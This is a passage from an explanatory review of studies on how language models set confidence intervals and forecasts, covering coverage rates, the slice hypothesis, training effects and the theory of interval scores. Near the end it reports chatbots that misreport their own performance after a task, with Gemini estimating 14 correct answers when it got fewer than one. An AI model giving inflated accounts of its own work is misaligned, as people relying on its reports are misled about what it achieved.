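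Coverage also depended on the size of the answer. When the answer was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, coverage was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several.

Qin and Andriushchenko applied the interval score to the logarithms of the bounds and the answer so that large quantities would not dominate the average. At the 90% level, a range whose upper bound is twice its lower bound adds 0.7 points for width, and missing the truth by a factor of two adds 13.9. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.3 points. A range would need an upper bound about 1,500 times its lower bound to score that much from width alone, so most of the penalty probably came from misses. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a better average score.

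Coverage rose with more reasoning for some models, though only the change for Claude Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance would produce. In a version of the test with a short background text and no search tool, Opus's coverage rose from 65.4% at low reasoning effort to 72.6% at high effort. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 69.9% to 72.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 63.1% to 65.0%, while GPT-5.1 fell from 77.1% to 76.0%.

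All the models tended to give wider ranges on questions where their estimates were further from the truth. But Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true answer, which can create part of this pattern by itself. Suppose a model gives a range of 50 to 150. If the truth is 100, the relative width is 1 and the relative error of the midpoint is 0. If the truth is 10, the same range has a relative width of 10 and a relative error of 9. The models may therefore adjust their ranges less than the results suggest.

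### Statistics that models have to work out from memory

Coverage is much lower when models estimate obscure statistics without looking anything up. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked 11 models for 95% intervals on 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs. The researchers calculated the answers from large datasets and chose figures unlikely to appear in print. Coverage in their April 2026 results ranged from 9% to 44%.

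Larger models' ranges contained the true value more often. Claude Opus 4.5's did so 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same family. Opus's estimates were typically off by about 23% and Haiku's by about 90%, so Haiku would have needed far wider ranges to match Opus's coverage. More reasoning effort made ranges wider on average but did not reliably increase coverage.

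Some ranges missed the true figure because they were in the wrong place. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true figure was 40%. Missing answers make the models hard to compare, since a model that skips difficult questions looks better than it is. Most models gave usable answers to more than three quarters of the questions, but DeepSeek's reasoning model at low effort failed on 89% because it used up its token allowance before answering.

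The wording of the questions may have contributed to the low coverage. One question asks for the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", with a 95% confidence interval, but does not define "extremely high". A statistician could also take the interval to mean a survey's margin of error, which is only a percentage point or two when thousands of people respond. Hobor and colleagues did not test whether clearer questions would have produced wider intervals.

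*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study that questioned models more carefully and got less uniform results. Its 178 questions were built from the same health survey, a database of company finances, and a set of job advertisements from the website Glassdoor, which Hobor and colleagues also used. A typical question asked for the average weight of American adults with diabetes whose blood mercury was within a certain range. Models gave a whole probability distribution and were told to express their uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals.

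In a normal distribution, 80% of true values should fall within 1.3 standard deviations of the mean and 95% within two. For the best models, more than 80% fell within two standard deviations on the health and job questions, but on the company questions it took three to reach 80%. In results from October 2025, Renda and colleagues conclude that models were overconfident about health and company finances but underconfident about jobs. The two studies used different models and questions, so the clearer instructions are only one possible reason for the difference. Renda and colleagues also tried asking for the distribution in several ways, which made little difference.

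The answers about jobs were underconfident but still poor. Renda and colleagues compared each model's CRPS with that of a simple estimate based on five randomly chosen cases. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.4 times worse than this estimate on jobs, 1.2 times worse on health and about the same on company finances. The comparison makes the model look better than it is on company finances, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums and a sample of five often misses them.

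### Whether a higher stated level produces a wider range

People barely widen their ranges when researchers ask for more confidence, and early tests found the same in language models. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (2025), Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues asked two OpenAI models for ranges at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%. The questions came from general knowledge exams, medical exams and a set of questions about company reports. The table gives coverage at three of the levels, as of April 2025.

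| Model | Questions | 60% level | 80% level | 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | General knowledge | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | Company reports | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General knowledge | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Medicine | 49% | 49% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Company reports | 7% | 6% | 6% |

On general knowledge questions, GPT-4o mini's ranges were slightly too wide when it was asked for 60% confidence and much too narrow when it was asked for 95%. Block and Harper's participants showed the same pattern, and their 50% and 90% ranges contained the truth almost equally often.

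Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the stated confidence level and the width of the ranges. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because the true answers ran from below zero to nearly 10 trillion. Widths would differ so much between questions that they would hide any widening on the same question as the confidence level rose.

Newer models widen their intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, but not enough. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. The intervals widened at each step, but coverage fell further short of the stated level. Epstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, with coverage levelling off below the target. Omitting the level from the request lowered GPT-5.4's coverage from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%, so these models' default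 range is closer to a two-thirds interval than to a 90% one.

### Forecasts when rapid growth stops

More capable models usually forecast better, but Merrill, Lee and Karger found an exception in *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026). They tested up to 29 models on series that grow faster and faster and may then start to fall, such as the number of cases in an epidemic. They asked each model to estimate the values that the outcome had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below, scored the answers with the CRPS, and compared the scores with an index of each model's general capability.

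The first test used 50 simulated epidemics. Models were given 60 steps of the rising phase as plain numbers, without being told what the numbers measured, and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. In the simulation, a public health measure then brought cases down. The rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62, so more capable models tended to do worse. When growth was linear before a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61. The problem therefore requires accelerating growth as well as a sudden fall.

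The best real-world evidence comes from measles in the United States between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. Merrill and colleagues used 1,339 seasons in individual states and territories, without selecting for severity. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead, though the uncertainty at 20 weeks was large (−0.69 to −0.03). They also found negative correlations for COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but they had picked those cases because the growth trend was known to have broken. For influenza, which rises less steeply, the correlation did not reverse.

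More capable models raised their 90% point to follow the growth but left their 10% point roughly where it was. This widened the range between the two, so the error is not overprecision in the usual sense. Coverage might not reveal the problem, but the CRPS does. In the single-quantile version of the score, the penalty for a 90% point that is too high is a tenth of its distance from the truth. If a model puts that point at a million cases and there are 1,000, the penalty is about 100,000.

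The most extreme example is a forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but still extrapolated the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions can miss such errors. Merrill and colleagues also had models forecast a simulated strategy game. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country's treasury would grow (a correlation of +0.45 between capability and performance), but worse on the longest forecasts of the actual amounts (−0.42). A model that forecasts twice the current amount and one that forecasts a thousand times the current amount would both confidently answer "yes" when asked whether the amount will grow.

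The correlations show which models did worse, but not by how much, and a few very large errors can dominate a model's average score. Capable models also differ from weaker ones in many other ways. Merrill and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training made the score at least ten times worse on 41% of the simulated epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

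Telling models what the numbers measured sometimes helped. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but for hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference. The results therefore apply most clearly when someone gives a model a column of figures without explaining them.

### Why coverage differs so much between studies

The stated confidence level explains little of the variation in coverage, since a 95% interval from a normal distribution is only about a fifth wider than a 90% one. The choice of questions matters much more. In Bahaj and colleagues' study, the same model's 90% intervals contained the truth for 68% of general knowledge questions and 19% of questions about company reports. The prompts they describe included the question but not the report it was about, so the model often had little relevant information. Hobor and colleagues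 deliberately chose obscure statistics, while some of the news questions had answers that a model could look up.

Access to information can help or hurt. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, background text generally improved coverage. The search tool helped GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 most, though they still had the lowest coverage. But when Hobor and colleagues let several models search the web, the new estimates were closer to the truth only 40% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled. That trial was small and measured accuracy, not coverage. The results may differ because a news article can contain the exact figure a forecaster needs, while a search for an obscure statistic may turn up a figure for a slightly different group of people.

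How the question is asked also affects models' calibration, as it does people's. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026), models gave the probability that an estimate was within a fixed number of years of the truth. For a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, giving an average probability of 80.5% when 92.0% of the estimates were that close. For the narrowest margin, their average of 34.2% was too high.

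None of these studies gave people and models the same questions. The closest human equivalent to Hobor and colleagues' test is McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, in which people estimated percentages from memory. Their 90% intervals contained the truth about 40% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well with 95% intervals, and most of the other models did worse. But half of the questions people answered were about their own university or industry, which is easier than estimating health statistics for narrow groups, so the figures don't show whether people or models are better at setting intervals.

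### Whether newer models do better

Newer models generally give better ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko found higher coverage in newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than in their predecessors. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, however, coverage rose by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance, and the interval score got worse.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models, including the recent GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on invented datasets, with questions such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. The models wrote and ran code to estimate each effect with a 95% interval. Leban and colleagues knew the true effects because they had generated the data by computer.

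Every model's intervals contained the truth less than 95% of the time, on both a realistic exam and a harder one. About three-quarters of the misses were intervals centred close to the truth but too narrow. On one difficult problem, the intervals from all eight leading models missed the true effect in each of three attempts, even though their estimates were only about 9% off.

Newer models still did better than older ones overall. On the harder exam, Leban and colleagues combined the errors in estimates and intervals into one score, where lower is better. The score fell from 3.2 for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 for GPT-6 Astra, and from 2.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 1.2 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra also had the highest share of correct answers on the questions marked right or wrong, but it came fourth on the harder exam because its intervals were weaker than its estimates.

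These results show that models can give poor intervals even when they have the data and tools to calculate them. Because the intervals were calculated from data, the results don't measure how well the same models would do from memory or in forecasting the news. In another problem, reasonable methods gave estimates from 0.11 to 0.82 when the true effect was 0.42. An interval calculated with only one of those methods leaves out the uncertainty about which method to use.

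## Why language models' intervals are too narrow

Epstein and colleagues think a language model leaves out some of its uncertainty whenever it gives a range, because it uses only part of what it could infer about the answer. Their evidence comes from FermiEval, a test they published in October 2025.

### The slice hypothesis

FermiEval uses rough estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Epstein and colleagues kept 500 questions for testing and used another 500 to tune their corrections. Every answer is a power of ten, and the model gives its range as two whole-number exponents. For the pennies, a range of 12 to 14 means 1 trillion to 100 trillion, which contains the listed answer of 10 trillion (10¹³).

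The main test covered small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time on average, and coverage hardly rose as the stated confidence level increased. The answer key is approximate, so errors in it may explain a few of the misses.

To explain the flat coverage, Epstein and colleagues suppose that a model can infer a full probability distribution for the answer but uses only one slice of it at a time. The slice holds a share β of the probability, and its position changes at random each time someone asks. The model treats the slice as the whole distribution. For a 90% interval, it cuts 5% off each end of the slice, so the interval holds 90% of β. If the full distribution is calibrated, then:

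coverage = β × stated level

When β is 0.65, coverage cannot exceed 65%, however high the stated confidence level. The table compares this prediction with GPT-4o mini's results. The last column shows intervals that the researchers built from the model's token probabilities.

| Stated level | Predicted coverage, β = 0.65 | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
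| 90% | 58.5% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 62% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

The predictions are close, but they only weakly support the hypothesis. The value of 0.65 comes from the same results it is supposed to explain, and with 500 questions, each result has a margin of error of about 4 points. A model that ignored the stated level would fit the results equally well.

The hypothesis does badly at lower confidence levels, which test it better. In Bahaj and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini's 95% intervals contained the truth for 67% of general knowledge questions, which implies a β of about 0.7. Its 60% intervals should then have contained the truth 42% of the time, but the actual figure was 69%. A slice can't produce coverage above the stated level unless the full distribution is already too wide. A simpler explanation for both studies, at least for this model, is that the width of its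 intervals doesn't depend on the stated level.

The hypothesis also suggests a remedy, which is to ask the same question many times, then take the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper ones. If the slice moves, the lower bound moves with it. With β at 0.65, the lower bounds of a model's 90% intervals would be spread evenly between the 3% and 38% quantiles of the full distribution. The 5% quantile of those bounds would then be exactly the 5% quantile of the full distribution, where the lower bound belongs.

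Epstein and colleagues proved that, with enough repetitions, this remedy gives the right interval for any β if the hypothesis is true. They report no test of it, and they left a related method untested because it needed too many samples. The remedy would achieve little with a model that gives nearly the same bounds every time. The correction they did test, conformal widening, stretches intervals by an amount measured on other questions. It brought coverage close to the stated levels.

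### Whether models hold a wider belief than they state

The slice hypothesis assumes that a model's full belief is wider than the range it gives. GPT-4o mini's token probabilities support this, since intervals built from them contained the answer far more often than the intervals it stated. These wider intervals had a worse average interval score at the 90% level, where it rose from 27.9 to 33.3, but a better one at the 99% level, where it fell from 238 to 191. The other two companies did not provide enough token probabilities for the same comparison.

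Researchers can also look for uncertainty in a model's activations, the numbers it computes before it writes anything. Piskorz and colleagues trained networks to do this, and the networks' 90% ranges held about 91% of the model's sampled answers. When networks trained on invented time series were tested on real ones, their 90% ranges held only 68% of the samples. The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They did not compare the networks' ranges with intervals the model states, or check whether the ranges contained the true value.

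Most other work on this question concerns the probability that an answer is right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models' stated confidence with their token probabilities and found only a weak relation on average. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small assistant models often give nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, even though their token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) presents evidence that a model forms an assessment separate from its token probabilities while it answers, and retrieves that assessment when asked how confident it is.

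Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They asked two small assistant models factual questions, then asked how confident the models were on a scale from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one in the transcript and asked about confidence again. In some cases confidence fell sharply, and the researchers traced which components caused the difference. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the difference, and the group was largely the same across different sets of questions.

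Zhao and colleagues then altered these components while the models gave their confidence. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. On one set of questions, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. A uniform drop in confidence could produce much of this improvement, so it doesn't show that the models became better at recognising their mistakes. It does show that researchers can change a model's stated confidence without changing its answers.

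A model's internal uncertainty can therefore differ from the uncertainty it states. For ranges, the only direct comparison of the two here uses GPT-4o mini's token probabilities.

### Changes after pretraining

Pretrained models are often well calibrated if researchers measure their confidence by how often they give the same answer, instead of asking them to state it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers were some form of "Paris", the model's confidence was 70%. In more than 650 tests across many model sizes, pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated by this measure.

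Pretraining rewards calibration because it scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to each of its top answers to certain questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Moving some probability to other answers would improve its score, and long training should find such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. It is an assumption that pretraining finds these improvements, though their results support it.

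Later training can undo this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which had also been trained on preferences between pairs of answers. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same proper score as pretraining, but the preference method does not.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar change in six open models. On multiple-choice questions, the assistant versions were 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained ones, but their calibration error was 13 points higher. Putting the questions in the chat format that assistants normally use raised the calibration error by nearly 3 more points.

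The assistant version of a model is sometimes better calibrated than the pretrained version. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared the two versions in eight pairs of models on sorting requests into categories. The assistant version was worse calibrated in five pairs and better calibrated in three, and in two of those three its calibration error was roughly half that of the pretrained version.

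Preference training could cause overconfidence if the people or programs judging answers prefer confident ones. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that the models developers use to score answers often favour confident ones, whether or not they are right. This makes the explanation plausible, but it has not been shown for intervals. Merrill and colleagues found that numerical forecasts were much worse after assistant training, but the ranges in their study were often too wide at the top rather than too narrow.

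Rewards for correct answers can also cause overconfidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one encourages guessing and can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with this kind of reward makes models too confident in wrong answers.

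Yet reasoning models, which developers train largely with such rewards, can be better than chat models at stating their confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right was 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for six chat models. Some of the chat models were much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. Reasoning models may also do better because they can work out a probability before they state it.

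### An algorithm that creates overconfidence

Training can produce overconfidence even when the reward is a proper score. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a small model to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a certain feature of a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. One of the training algorithms they compared was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular method that samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Removing the division reduced calibration error from 0.29 to 0.04.

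Dividing by the standard deviation can make training favour the more overconfident forecast. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model's two sampled forecasts are 90% and 99%. If the event happens, the 99% forecast scores 0.10 better, and if it doesn't, the 99% forecast scores 2.30 worse. On average it scores 0.38 worse, so training should favour the 90% forecast. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so training favours the 99% forecast because it scores better four times out of five.

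In a simulation with known probabilities, the training algorithm GRPO pushed every forecast to 1% or 99%, depending only on whether the true probability was below or above one half. This shows that a training algorithm can cause overconfidence by itself. But the forecasts were for yes-or-no events, and we don't know how much this effect contributes to the narrow intervals of commercial models.

### Imitation and missing knowledge

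Language models learn from text written by people, whose 90% intervals contain the truth about half the time, so the models may have picked up the same habits. One sign of imitation is that models round their confidence figures, as people often do. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 91% of the chat models' figures were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% of the reasoning models' figures. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' confidence changed in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same.

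Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. When they took pretrained models' confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, the average calibration error was 0.06. When they asked for a percentage instead, the error was 0.39 for the same models and 0.61 for the assistant versions in chat format. Much of the error in stated confidence was therefore present before assistant training. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each answer the right probability, but it teaches the model to write about confidence the way people do. The error may also arise because pretrained models are bad at following the instruction to give a percentage. None of these studies tested imitation directly, which would require changing the text that models learn from.

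Lack of knowledge explains why a model's estimates are wrong, but not why its ranges are narrow. The models in Hobor and colleagues' study guessed too low on American health questions. They beat a fixed guess of 50% almost every time for conditions that affected fewer than 20% of people, but only 58% of the time for conditions that affected more than half. Many of the misses on FermiEval must also have been large. Even if GPT-4o mini's 90% intervals were five powers of ten wide on average, its interval score implies that the average miss was about three powers of ten, or a factor of 1,000, though a few enormous errors may account for much of that average.

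Renda and colleagues compared estimates from OpenAI's o4-mini with estimates based on five random cases. The model's estimates were closer to the truth 74% of the time on health, 51% on company finances and 37% on jobs. A model with this little knowledge could still reach 95% coverage by giving very wide ranges, so missing knowledge leads to overprecision only when the ranges aren't wide enough to account for it.

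### Overconfidence on hard questions

Like people, models are most overconfident on hard questions. Across the tests in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. On easy science and reading questions, however, models were underconfident. In the test with margins of up to 20 years, models estimated how long people of a given sex and age would live. They gave their estimates a 34% chance of falling within the narrowest margin, but the true chance was under 10%. When the best achievable chance of success fell by 10 percentage points, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in chat models but 2 in reasoning models.

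*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found the same pattern in all 12 models it tested. The GPT model's gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 11 points on standard tasks to 37 on hard ones, and the Claude model went from slightly underconfident to overconfident by 20 points.

People and models may still make the error for different reasons. If confidence tracks accuracy imperfectly, it will usually fall less than accuracy as questions get harder, whatever produces the confidence. Moore and Healy's explanation of people's estimates of their own scores relies on the same statistical effect.

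Xu and colleagues found that models responded less to difficulty than people do. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that people who were 100% sure of an answer were right 81% of the time. As certainty fell, overconfidence shrank in people but grew in models.

### Which human explanations apply to models

Naive sampling applies to language models only by analogy. People base a range on a few remembered cases because their short-term memory is small, but a language model can take in thousands of cases at once. The closest equivalent is a model that follows one line of reasoning and treats its assumptions as certain. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this also makes beliefs too narrow, and they recommend averaging over many lines of reasoning, but they did not measure the effect. Nakkiran and colleagues' results suggest that repeated reasoning would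 not always give the right spread. When pretrained models reasoned through mathematics problems, their answers varied too much, while assistant models' answers to harder problems varied too little.

Anchoring has a better-supported counterpart in language models, although it works differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how they measured confidence. Xu and colleagues reduced overconfidence by asking for confidence first and the answer separately. But when people give a best estimate first, their intervals usually stay the same or get wider. Both model experiments measured confidence that an answer was right, so it's unclear whether giving an estimate first also narrows a model's intervals.

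Training could give models a preference for informative answers if the people who rate answers like precise ones. The evidence for this is indirect. Qin and Andriushchenko found that models' ranges had lower coverage when the request didn't mention a confidence level, which fits a habit of giving informative ranges. A simple test would be to ask models how likely their own 90% intervals are to contain the truth, as Teigen and Jørgensen did with people. If models, like those people, gave answers near 50%, their intervals would not match their own stated beliefs.

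The explanation most likely to apply to both people and language models is that they overlook ways they could be wrong. Leban and colleagues' models sometimes did this when they calculated an interval with one method and ignored the others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* argues that any fallible system can lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing. It also compares reasoning models' better calibration to the benefit people get from considering why they might be wrong. But more reasoning did not reliably improve coverage in Hobor and colleagues' tests, so reasoning longer may not help models find the possibilities they missed.

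Soll and colleagues found that people know they lack knowledge but don't widen their distributions enough. There is a partial parallel in models whose internal signals are more informative than their stated confidence. The parallel remains a conjecture because nobody in these studies repeated, with models, the experiment that separated the two kinds of uncertainty in people.

People and chatbots also differ in how they revise their estimates of their own performance after a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on several tasks and then to estimate how they had done. Someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 afterwards. The chatbots did not make this adjustment. Google's Gemini predicted that it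 would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14. The chatbots had no feedback from a scoring rule, and answering questions does not change a model's parameters, so a lasting correction would require further training.

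## What training on a proper scoring rule can and cannot guarantee

Further training could provide that correction by rewarding a model for ranges with a good interval score. On average, the score is best when the ranges match the uncertainty the model actually faces. But training produces such ranges only if the reward applies to the ranges themselves, there are enough questions to learn from, and training continues after most of the possible improvement in the score.

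### Where the best range lies

Suppose a model gives a range from l to u for an unknown number X. Its expected interval score is

expected score = (u − l) + (2/α) × E[max(l − X, 0)] + (2/α) × E[max(X − u, 0)]

where α is 0.10 for a 90% range. Raising the upper bound by one unit adds one point of width. It also saves 2/α points of penalty, but only when X lies above the bound. The slope of the expected score is therefore

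change in score per unit of u = 1 − (2/α) × P(X > u)

The score is lowest where the slope is zero, so P(X > u) = α/2. The same argument for the lower bound gives P(X < l) = α/2. At the 90% level, the best range leaves a 5% chance that X falls below it and a 5% chance that X falls above it. If the chance of exceeding the upper bound is 8%, raising the bound slightly reduces the penalty by 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 points for each point of added width, so the model should raise it. If the chance is 2%, the reduction is only 0.4 points, so the model should lower it.

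Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) show in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that the best range stays the same if the score applies any increasing function to the bounds and the answer, such as the logarithm that Qin and Andriushchenko used.

Brehmer and Gneiting show that no score can favor exactly the ranges that have a 90% chance of containing the truth, although a developer might prefer such a score. Suppose one existed, and that range A has a 90% chance under each of two possible beliefs about the answer, while range B has a 95% chance under one and 85% under the other. Range A would have the better expected score under each belief, and so also under an even mixture of the two. But range B also has a 90% chance under the mixture, so the two ranges should tie, which is a contradiction.

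No score can reward the shortest 90% range for every kind of distribution that forecasters meet in practice. If waiting times for a bus average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few long ones, the interval score is best for a range of about 0.5 to 30 minutes, which leaves a 5% chance on each side. A range of 0 to 23 minutes also has a 90% chance of containing the wait and is 22% narrower, but it scores worse on average because the remaining 10% is all above the range.

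### How little a slightly narrow range costs

The derivation shows where the best range is, but not how much a model loses by missing it. Suppose the truth follows a standard normal distribution and a model gives 90% ranges centred on zero, extending h units either side. The expected score is

2h + 40 × [φ(h) − h × (1 − Φ(h))]

where φ is the normal density and Φ(h) is the probability of a value below h.

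| Half-width h | Coverage | Expected score | Cost compared with the best range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 90% | 4.13 | none |
| 1.4 | 84% | 4.27 | 3% |
| 1.2 | 77% | 4.64 | 13% |
| 0.674 | 50% | 7.32 | 77% |

A model whose 90% ranges contain the truth half the time, as people's do, can improve its score a lot by widening them. Once coverage reaches 84%, further widening can improve the score by only about 3%. Each unit of extra width at the upper end improves the score by 4 points when the truth has a 25% chance of exceeding the upper bound, but by only 0.6 points when that chance is 8%.

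Near the best range, the expected interval score rises above its minimum roughly with the square of the error in width, so halving the error cuts the increase to about a quarter. A range with 87% coverage raises the expected score by less than 1%. *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (2011) studies this relationship for the pinball loss, the penalty for a single quantile, by measuring how far a forecast can be from the true quantile when its expected loss is close to the minimum. The interval score is the sum of two pinball losses, multiplied by 2/α.

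Such small differences are also hard to detect. A developer who scored the ranges with half-widths of 1.645 and 1.4 on the same questions would need about 500 questions for the difference in average score to reach twice its standard error. The developer could detect the narrower range's shortfall from 90% coverage by counting misses on about 140 questions. A developer who trains on the interval score should therefore check coverage separately.

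More accurate estimates can also offset the penalty for ranges that are too narrow. A model whose errors are 3% smaller than those of a perfectly calibrated model can get the same score even if its 90% ranges contain the true value only 84% of the time. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) gives an example with synthetic data in which the loss on new data kept falling during training while calibration got worse. When that loss was lowest, the model's ranges were narrower than the true noise in the data.

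### Scoring tokens, samples or stated ranges

Pretraining already uses a proper scoring rule, the log score, but applies it to the next token of existing text. If an author writes that a city has between 2 and 3 million people, the model gets a good score for predicting those words, whether or not the range is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that scoring tokens can still calibrate how often a model gives each answer, but in their theory this depends on how well the model can predict its own answer. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, a model has to change how it chooses its first word, which might be "It's" or "The". It therefore has to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to answer "Paris". The theory predicts calibration when a model can easily learn to make this estimate, which is harder when a long chain of reasoning comes before the answer.

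Developers who want numerical predictions often fine-tune a model on questions paired with the correct numbers, which applies the log score to the digits. If the answer is 300, putting probability on 299 improves the score no more than putting it on 900. With unlimited data, the true distribution would still score best, but the score doesn't help the model learn which numbers are close together. Because the training examples contain only single numbers, they also don't teach the model to state a range.

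Reinforcement learning can reward closeness instead. A common reward is minus the squared error of each sampled number. If the truth has mean m and the model always answers p, then

expected squared error = (p − m)² + variance of the truth

The best answer is always m. Any variance in the model's answers adds to the expected error, however uncertain the truth is. A model that fully optimised this reward would give the same number every time, so a range built from its repeated answers would have zero width.

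*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring several answers together with the CRPS, which gives credit for spread. Each answer is then rewarded according to how much worse the set would score without it. Suppose the truth is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. The set has a CRPS of 0.89. Without the 8 it would be 1.25, and without the 3 it would be 1.00, so the 8 gets more than three times as much reward as the 3. Squared error would give the 8 the lowest reward of the three, but here it improves the set because the other two answers are both too low.

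The version of the CRPS that Park and colleagues use is slightly biased toward too little spread. It gives credit for spread based on the average distance between all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself, where the distance is always zero. With their 12 answers per question, this makes the credit a twelfth too small. A model that maximized this reward would leave out the extreme tails, so 90% ranges taken from its answers would contain the truth only about 82% of the time. Excluding the self-pairs would remove the bias. Rescaling the spread after training, as Park and colleagues do, can also offset it.

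If the model states a range, developers can apply the interval score to each sampled range separately. Giving the same range every time doesn't worsen the model's score, because the width already expresses its uncertainty.

Even when the reward is a proper scoring rule, the training algorithm can push a model away from the best answer. In Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiments, GRPO did this by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. The models were right 67% or 68% of the time with or without the division, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

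Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores could also make ranges much too narrow, although Bereket and Leskovec did not test this. Suppose a model's sampled 90% ranges share a centre and differ slightly in width. When they contain the truth, the narrowest scores a little better than the rest, and when they miss, the widest scores much better. The division makes these two differences equally large, so training would narrow the ranges as long as more than half of them contained the truth, and coverage would drift towards 50%.

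### Learning from too few examples

The guarantee applies to the average score over all the questions a model might face, but training uses a limited set. Ranges that score best on that set tend to be too narrow for new questions. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for quantile regression, which fits a formula for a quantile by minimising the pinball loss.

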